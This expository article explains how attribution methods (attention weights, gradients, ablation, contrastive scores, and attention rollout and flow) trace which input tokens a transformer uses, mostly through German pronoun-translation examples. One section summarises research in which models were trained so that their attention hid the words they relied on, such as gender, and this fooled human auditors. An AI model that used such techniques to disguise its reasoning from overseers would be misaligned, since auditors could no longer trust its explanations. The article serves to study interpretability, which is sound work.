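# How Attribution and Probing Trace the Source Context a Transformer Uses

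## What it means for a prediction to use a source token

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models and machine-translation systems. It produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on both the source, which is the input (such as an English sentence to be translated into German), and the target prefix, which is the output so far. Attribution methods try to measure how much a given prediction depends on each part of the source and prefix. Researchers use the resulting scores to debug failures and look for biases, but they have argued for years about whether the scores really measure this dependence.

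English uses "it" for a bat, an attic or a car, but a German pronoun must match the gender of its noun: "er" for masculine, "sie" for feminine and "es" for neuter. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,000 test cases built around this choice. In one of them, "It could get tangled in your hair" follows a sentence that mentions a bat. The German word for bat, "Fledermaus", is feminine, so the translation should begin with "Sie". The second sentence alone doesn't determine the pronoun. If a model outputs "Sie", it may have used the word "bat", or it may have produced the right pronoun for some other reason.

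### From tokens to logits

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), describes an English–German model with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (512 numbers in the standard version of that model). The model adds a code for the token's position to this vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position.

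Information moves between positions through attention. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, eight in the original model. For position *i*, a head computes a weighted average over positions *j*:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the current vector at position *j*, $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. To compute the weights for position *i*, the head derives a "query" vector from position *i* and a "key" vector from each position *j*. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 over all *j*. Another matrix maps the heads' outputs back to the full width. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

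Residual connections and layer normalisation also complicate attribution. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so a position keeps part of its old content even when a head attends entirely to other positions. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, how much one token's part counts depends on what the other tokens contributed. The 2017 model normalised after each block, but modern ones normalise before it, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

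After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary token, which gives every token a raw score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logit of "sie" is 4 higher than that of "er", then "sie" is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

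### Where the source sits

The 2017 transformer has two stacks. The encoder processes the source with self-attention, in which every position can draw on every other. The decoder generates the output, and each of its layers has two kinds of attention. Self-attention covers the target prefix, with a mask that blocks later positions. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, and it is the only route by which the source reaches the decoder. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability of a translation *y* of a source *x* as

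$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix. They complain that earlier work had mostly scored the source tokens and left out the prefix, though both stand on the right of the bar.

A decoder-only model processes source and output as one sequence in a single stack, where each position attends to itself and to the positions before it. It has no cross-attention to inspect, and a single head divides its weights between source tokens and the target prefix. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominant design today, but its comparison of models from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters did not clearly favor it. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, while the encoder-decoder models, after instruction tuning, did as well or better on various tasks and ran more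 efficiently. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still recommends considering encoder-decoder models where input and output are clearly separate, as in translation.

Leaving out the target prefix would be a mistake, especially for pronouns. "The car" can be correctly translated as "das Auto", which is neuter, or "der Wagen", which is masculine. A pronoun referring to the car in the next sentence must then be "es" or "er" to match the noun's gender, although the English is identical in both cases. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) gives a similar example in which two correct translations of "prototype" require different agreement. So even a perfect account of how the model handled the English words could miss the German token that determined the pronoun.

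### Four questions in one

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as one score per input position for a single prediction. The score is signed if the method can distinguish support for the prediction from evidence against it. This definition does not specify what the score measures, and the question "which tokens did the model use?" can mean at least four things.

Attention weights, which the model computes anyway, show how much a head draws on each position in a given layer. But by then the vector at a position no longer represents only its own token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, pointed out that information from different tokens becomes increasingly mixed in higher layers, and they proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing the weights back to the input. In the bat example, a head in an upper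 layer might put most of its weight on the vector at "tangled" and pick up the gender of "bat" from there.

Use can also be defined by how sensitive the output is to a token. The gradient of a logit with respect to the token's embedding gives the rate at which the logit would change if the embedding moved slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls such methods local, because they describe the model's behaviour only near the current input. In text, no other word lies a tiny step away from "bat", so the small change doesn't correspond to any sentence that someone could write.

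The share of the score that a token supplied can differ from how sensitive the score is to that token. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of future capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The second has the much larger gradient, but if x₁ is 100,000 and x₂ is 1,000, the first supplies 105,000 of the final sum and the second only 10,000. An input with zero gradient can even supply the whole output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on geoscience, shows this with the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). When both inputs are zero, the output is 1 and all of it comes from the cosine term, but the cosine is flat there, so only X₁ has a nonzero gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for transformers.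 Decomposition methods distribute the logit itself backward through the network, and the part that reaches a token is its relevance, whereas gradient methods explain the logit's derivatives.

On the last reading, which is counterfactual, a prediction uses a token if the prediction would change without it. Testing this involves removing, masking or replacing the token, running the model again and comparing the results, a procedure known as ablation. Ablation is appealing because it is an experiment on the model and requires no theory of the model's internals. But it is slow, since every token requires its own run, and Ancona and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on how many features are removed at a time.

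A small invented case shows how far apart the four answers can lie. A model receives three English sentences, "There is a bat in the attic. The bat is asleep. It is harmless," and has to output only the last one in German, so the target prefix is empty. The attic ("Dachboden") is masculine and would call for "er". Let *a* and *b* stand for the two mentions of "bat", each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and suppose that the logit of "sie" exceeds that of "er" by

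$$m = 4 \cdot \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Either mention alone produces the full margin of 4, and having both does not increase it. Suppose also that the relevant attention head puts most of its weight on the nearer mention.

| Question | First "bat" | Second "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Effect of a slight change | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the margin | 2 | 2 |
| Margin lost if this token alone is absent | 0 | 0 |

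The zeros in the second row arise because *a* + *b* is 2, well past the point where the formula levels off, and those in the last row arise because the other mention is still there. Deleting both mentions drops the margin from 4 to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the network behind this example to show how gradients and single deletions both fail once a signal saturates. The paper's method compares the input with a reference, here a text with no bat in it, and divides the whole difference between the two tokens.

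All four rows are correct, but the conclusion drawn from a row can be wrong. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues state the usual inference from ablation: if removing a token leaves the prediction unchanged, the token has no influence. If we apply that inference to each mention of "bat" in turn, we wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them. Adding up ablation scores, on the other hand, overstates influence when two tokens are each necessary. The German word for a baseball bat, "Schläger", is masculine, so a model might need both "bat" and "flew" to arrive at "sie". Removing either word then lowers the margin by the full 4, so the two scores add up to 8, twice the actual margin.

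### Why "sie" and not "er"

The example scored a margin between two candidates, and that was already a choice. A next-token prediction settles many things at once, such as part of speech, number and gender, and a score for the bare logit of "sie" lumps the evidence for all of them together. Contrastive attribution asks instead why the model preferred one token, the target, to a specific alternative, the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three existing methods by replacing the target's score with the difference between the target's and the foil's. For the gradient this gives

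$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

with $q$ the model's output for the target $y_t$ or the foil $y_f$. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking", and ordinary scores tend to single out "from", the word just before the gap. That explains the "-ing" and little else. Against the foil "crying" the evidence shifts to "dog"; against "walking" it shifts to "stop".

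They also tried English–French translation, where "it" poses the same problem as in German. For "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", the English word "vase" scored highly for the masculine "il" with or without a foil. With "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" in the target prefix, which carry the gender, mattered too. This is one hand-picked sentence, but the result is what we would expect from the grammar.

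Their larger test used English sentences in which a known word determines the grammatical form of another, as "teenagers" determines "themselves". They measured how highly each method ranked the known word, with 1 meaning it always came first. For the gender of reflexive pronouns in GPT-2, one gradient method scored 0.47 without a foil and 0.79 with one. For agreement between a determiner and its noun ("that store"), the foil instead lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.60. In those sentences the deciding word always comes directly before the prediction, where ordinary scores are high anyway, so the 0.98 is probably less impressive than it looks.

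These methods all start from a prediction, whereas a probe starts from the model's internal vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors, for instance, to predict from the vector at "it" whether the antecedent is feminine. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information. As Arras and colleagues note, this evidence is correlational, and a model can encode the gender of "bat" even if its choice of pronoun doesn't depend on it.

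### Faithful or merely plausible

Someone who knows German and sees "bat" highlighted in a heat map, a display that colours each token by its score, will find the explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible but completely unfaithful. For example, in the training text that Müller and colleagues used, "it" lined up with "es" about 33% of the time, with "sie" 8% and with "er" 6%. A model that had learned only these frequencies would output "es" for every "it" and would be right whenever the noun was neuter. A heat map that highlighted the neuter noun would then be convincing but false, because the model had not used the noun.

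Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a plausible explanation with a faithful one. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-made answer keys, because these record what a model should do rather than what it does.

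By that standard, Yin and Neubig's grammar test measures plausibility, since it rewards scores that highlight the words a linguist would pick. Their user study comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Ten graduate students had to predict which of two words GPT-2 chose, and the model was wrong in half of the cases. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. Compared with no explanation, contrastive scores raised accuracy by a similar small amount whether the model was wrong (from 48% to 52%, barely above chance) or right (from 74.5% to 79%).

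Heat maps also rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The example of the two bats in the attic violates it. Since any explanation simplifies the model, they expect that a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation fails. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a given model and task or even a given kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, keeps the same two definitions and still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

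## Whether attention weights explain predictions

Many published heat maps display attention weights, and in 2019 researchers began to dispute whether such maps explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used an older design than the transformer, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) followed by a single attention layer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates a vector as it goes. A BiLSTM does this from both ends, so the vector at each word can carry information from the whole text. The attention layer then computes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses that average to label the text.

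Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered. Changing the weights a lot should also change the prediction, since otherwise the changed weights would explain it just as well. Neither expectation held consistently in their experiments, and they concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

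### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text they ranked the words by attention weight and again by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For film reviews τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two-thirds of pairs. Averages on the other datasets ran from 0.08 to 0.47. Comparing the attention ranking with a ranking by the effect of removing each word gave similar figures.

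Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a definitive account of a model either. But gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and their arbitrary order lowers τ, but this noise should reduce the agreement between gradients and removal just as much. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part of the paper convincing and did not challenge it.

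The averages were probably low because the BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer weighs them. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that handled each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

An easier test for attention is whether the weights rank the vectors that the attention layer receives by importance to the prediction, whatever words those vectors represent. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen weights in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of the models averaged over sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Even with so few sentences, in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the class.

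That may only mean that several sentences pointed to the same class. So they also removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the class changed. In every model whose vectors mixed in information from other words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models with no mixing, the attention order generally did at least as well as the gradient order.

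### Different weights, same prediction

To test their other premise, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one scathing film review, the original weights were highest on "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They found other weights that were highest on "was" and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

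"Attention is not Explanation" also reports a search, on each classification dataset, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The difference was measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69, and the search often found weights close to that maximum. The results were different for detecting diabetes from hospital notes. For patients who had the disease, a few words probably determined the prediction, and moving attention away from them did change it.

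Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, the model never produced the substitute weights and perhaps never could, because its attention layer had learned to work with the other layers. Second, finding another explanation does not make the original one false, unless we require that there be only one. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can reach that number in many ways. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both possibilities in their own discussion.

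Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed fairer tests, again on BiLSTMs. They first gave every word equal weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 at best), in one case from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped those datasets, arguing that a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied from that alone. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the divergences that Jain and Wallace found there are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

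Next they trained an adversary, a complete model meant to match the original's predictions with different weights. It succeeded, and on film reviews its weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, while its F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But for the same change in output, its weights could not move as far from the original's as when Jain and Wallace set them freely for each text.

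Finally, they imposed various weights on a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and compared its F1 scores:

| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

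On reviews, the adversary's weights performed worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words and predictions, which seems right. But a word can be a good clue for the simple network even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it, so the test is better evidence about the task than about the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

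### Training a model to hide what it uses

The complaint about weights that no model produces does not apply to Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, who trained models to compute misleading weights themselves. They chose a set $I$ of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} a_i\Big)$$

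Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on word *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows without limit as the forbidden words' share of the attention approaches 1. The other three papers tested only recurrent networks and simpler models. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT, a transformer that classifies a text from the vector at one special position. They blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that only this position could draw on both.

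In one task, "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" appended an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised models during training for attending to the review. Without the review, BERT classified sentiment at about chance (50.4% correct). With the penalty, it still classified over 90% correctly, although the review's share of attention fell from 96.2% to below 0.001%, even in the head that attended to it most. BERT must have used the review, since nothing else in the text revealed the sentiment. In a simpler model that applied attention directly to word embeddings, the embeddings of penalised words grew in magnitude, which offset their small attention weights. BiLSTMs instead passed information from the penalised words to neighbouring words.

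Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies highlighted by a BiLSTM's attention and asked whether gender had influenced the model's prediction that someone was a physician or a surgeon. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention but for none with manipulated attention, even though the model still relied on gender. This should worry anyone who audits models by their attention, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose attention nobody has manipulated.

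### Identical outputs in a transformer

For transformers, algebra alone guarantees that different weights can give the same output when the text is long enough. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this for a single attention head. Write the head's output at one position as $\sum_j a_j t_j$, where $t_j$ is the vector that position *j* would supply at full weight. Each $t_j$ has passed through a smaller vector of $d_v$ numbers, the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT. So the $t_j$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions, and keeping the output fixed puts at most $d_v$ conditions on the weights. Requiring that the weights still add up to 1 adds one more. For *n* tokens, that leaves at least

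$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without any effect. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step keeps them positive. With 128 tokens in BERT there are at least 63 such directions.

For example, a head of dimension 1 might receive the values 1, 2 and 3 from three tokens. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, but so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but this difference cannot affect any later layer because the head's output is the same.

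Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{proj}_N(a), \qquad N = \Big\{v : \sum_j v_j t_j = 0\Big\}$$

In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. These add up to 6/7, and in other cases some entries are negative, so effective attention weights need not form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) counts this as a defect and proposes a different correction that restores a probability distribution. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as texts grow longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaks on sentence separators, but effective attention does not.

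The objection that attention is not independent of the rest of the model also applies to this proof. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which the proof ignores. This requirement limits the alternative weights, and how much it does so depends on the size of the key vectors. The example still shows why the size of a weight alone cannot establish how much a token mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still argues against attention on the grounds that such alternatives exist.

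Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention that decoder-only models place on articles, prepositions and punctuation. Adding a bonus for these tokens before the softmax increased the attention on them by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters predicted no better, a larger Llama model seemed to get worse, and a fourth model showed mixed effects. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, not at the longer distances where they looked for better predictions.

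### Word alignment as a test

Translation looks like a better place to judge attention, because there it clearly matters. The recurrent English–German model of Pruthi and colleagues scored 24.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, but only 18.5 with equal weights. Translation also comes with a ready-made answer key. A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source words it translates, and people can draw the links by hand. To extract an alignment from attention, researchers usually average the heads of a layer and link each output word to the source token with the largest weight. The alignment error rate (AER) then compares the two sets of links:

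$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

*A* is the set of links the model proposes, *S* is the set the annotators marked as sure, and *P* is the sure links plus those marked as possible. Suppose the annotators draw three sure links between "The bat sleeps" and "Die Fledermaus schläft", and the model also proposes three links, one of which is wrong. The AER is then 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3), or about 33%.

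In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) trained a German–English transformer and tested it on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. Even in the best layer, its cross-attention had an alignment error rate of 47.7%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, an older statistical aligner. In most of the errors, cross-attention linked the output word to the source sentence's final punctuation mark or end-of-sentence marker.

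The paper's full title adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the final tokens supply almost no information, so attending to them lets the model rely on the target prefix. After "ladies and", for example, the word "gentlemen" hardly needs the source. To check this on one sentence, they added slight noise to the embeddings of either the source or the prefix and measured how much the probability of each output word varied. The prefix strongly affected the probability of "gentlemen", and the attention for that word did go to the final tokens. Across the test set, most of the attention went to the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, against 4.5% of auxiliary verbs, which fits the theory. But they didn't change the attention to see whether the prediction changed too, so "largely explain" seems too strong.

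Only one of the three critical papers they cite, the one by Pruthi and colleagues, tested a transformer, although they also suggest that earlier critics had mainly studied models like BERT and GPT-2.

They are right, though, that human alignments don't test faithfulness. In the bat example from the pronoun test set, an annotator would link "Sie" to "It". If the model took the gender from "bat" in the previous sentence, a faithful attribution would highlight "bat", which would count as an error under AER. The annotators also ignore the target prefix, and they align the reference translation, which may not contain the word that the model preferred. AER can even improve when the links are less informative about the prediction. It fell to 29.8% when Ferrando and Costa-jussà aligned the source with the word the decoder had just received instead of the one it was about to predict.

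### Why use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that saliency methods suit the usual goal of this debate better than attention does. Most participants wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and wanted a faithful answer that a model's developer could use. Saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and input removal, are designed for this purpose. They typically cover the whole path from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point along it. The paper adds that convenience doesn't justify using attention instead, because a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients could also use the gradients directly.

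The argument is hard to rebut for this purpose, but not every comparison favours saliency. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution maps from trained translation models into the attention layers of an untrained "student". Attention was among the three methods whose maps improved the student's translations most, ahead of several gradient methods. However, the maps covered the same translation that the student had to produce, so they could reveal part of the answer. Maps that resemble attention probably also have an advantage because the student receives them through its attention layers.

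Bastings and Filippova think saliency methods have limits too. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in training, so a drop in probability may reflect the odd input rather than the missing word. They also consider it legitimate to study what attention heads do, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a list of the words that mattered to the prediction.

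## Attention rollout and attention flow

Higher layers mix information from different tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema's two methods combine the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a given position. Both use only these weights, so they require no gradients or extra runs of the model, but they also ignore everything else the model computes.

### The attention graph

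Both methods represent the model as a graph, with one node for each position in each layer and one for each input token at the bottom. Each node connects to the nodes it attends to in the layer below, and each connection has an attention weight. Because a layer has several heads, each pair of nodes has several weights, which Abnar and Zuidema average. This can hide a specialised head. If one of eight heads puts 0.9 of its attention on "bat" and the others put none there, the average is 0.11, even if that head supplies the gender of a pronoun. To study a single head, they suggest using its own weights in its layer and the averages in every layer below, because its input already combines the output of all the earlier heads.

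The graph also has to include the residual connections. Stack the vectors at layer *l* into a matrix $V_l$, with one row per position, and let $W_{att}$ hold the averaged attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema write the layer as

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_{att}V_l = (W_{att} + I)\,V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $W_{att} + I$ adds up to 2, so they halve it:

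$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Under this correction, every position keeps half of its old content at each layer and draws the other half through attention.

### Products and bottlenecks

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. The share that travels along a whole path is then the product of the weights on it, and a token's score is the sum over all the paths that lead to it. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers computes exactly this sum:

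$$\tilde{A}(l) = A(l)\,A(l-1)\cdots A(1)$$

Row *i* of the result gives each input token's share of position *i* at layer *l*, and the shares add up to 1.

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a connection. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the chosen position if no connection carried more than its weight and everything that entered an intermediate node also left it. A single path can therefore carry only as much as the smallest weight along it. Finding the score is a maximum flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

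A model with two tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the first layer has the attention weights below. The correction turns them into

$$A_1 = 0.5\begin{bmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.6 & 0.4\end{bmatrix} + 0.5\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{bmatrix}$$

In the top layer, position 1 attends equally to both positions, so its row is [0.5, 0.5]. After the correction it is [0.75, 0.25]. Four paths lead down from position 1 at the top:

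| Path | Weights along it | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 to token 1 | 0.75, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Through position 2 to token 1 | 0.25, 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Through position 1 to token 2 | 0.75, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Through position 2 to token 2 | 0.25, 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

Rollout adds the products, which gives 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525 for token 1 and 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.475 for token 2. Flow adds the minimums, which gives 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 for token 1 and 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 for token 2. Dividing the flow values by their total of 1.5 gives shares of 0.567 and 0.433.

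Adding the minimums works here only because the two paths to each token share no connection. With three or more layers, two paths can leave the top through the same connection, and their combined flow can't exceed its capacity. The algorithm must then find the best way to divide that capacity.

The two flows add up to more than 1 because each calculation can use the network's full capacity. Computing a single flow to both tokens would keep the total at 1, but the division between them would be arbitrary. In the example, token 1 could receive anything from 0.35 to 0.85 of that total without exceeding a capacity limit. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that there is often more than one solution in practice, and they add a penalty term to select one. The same ambiguity matters in a dispute over whether flows are Shapley values, a way of dividing credit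 that comes from game theory.

Abnar and Zuidema give the computation for *d* layers and *n* tokens as proportional to *d*·*n*² for rollout and *d*²·*n*⁴ for flow. The rollout figure fits a single output position, where we multiply one row of the top matrix by each lower matrix in turn, using *n*² multiplications per layer. A map for every position requires multiplying whole matrices, which takes *n*³ multiplications per layer by the ordinary method. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, the formulas give about 120,000 steps for one row of rollout and about 14 billion for flow.

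That second number is an upper bound. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that their version of flow took about as long as other attribution methods in practice, though its running time still grows with the length of the text. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests shrinking the graph by skipping or merging layers, or by joining word fragments such as "predict" and "ed" into one node.

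### Agreement with blanking and gradients

To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer encoder to predict whether the next verb in an unfinished sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not the closer noun "cabinets". The model had six layers, eight heads and vectors of 128 numbers, and was right 96% of the time. It classified each sentence from the final vector at one special marker, so the researchers asked which tokens contributed to that vector.

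They compared each method's ranking of the tokens in 2,000 test sentences with rankings from blank-out and from gradients. Blank-out is a form of ablation that replaces one token at a time with a marker for unknown words and measures the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

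| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
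| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer already reaches 0.69, which makes sense because its weights still refer to actual tokens. Rollout through all six layers agrees with gradients only slightly better than raw first-layer attention does (0.54 versus 0.53), although flow does somewhat better (0.61). The experiment is good evidence that raw attention in the upper layers is misleading and that tracing it back corrects much of the problem, but it is weaker evidence that tracing reveals anything first-layer attention doesn't already show. Results also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for rollout's last-layer agreement with blank-out.

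Rollout oddly starts at 0.32 in the table, although in the first layer it differs from raw attention only by the residual correction. In the marker's row, the correction halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the marker's weight on itself, so the marker moves up while the words keep their order. If the rankings included the marker, this could explain the whole drop, since moving one item from the bottom to the top of a 15-item ranking can lower the correlation by almost 0.4.

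The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared in a pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with gradients on 100 samples, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They describe rollout and flow as slightly better, but all three rankings were almost unrelated to the gradients.

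They also looked at how BERT resolves pronouns. They hid the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about … book", compared the probabilities of "his" and "her", and checked how much of the hidden position's attention went to "author" and how much to "Sara". Rollout and flow both matched the model's preference, but raw attention in the last layer did not. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow matched, though two examples are too few to show which method is better.

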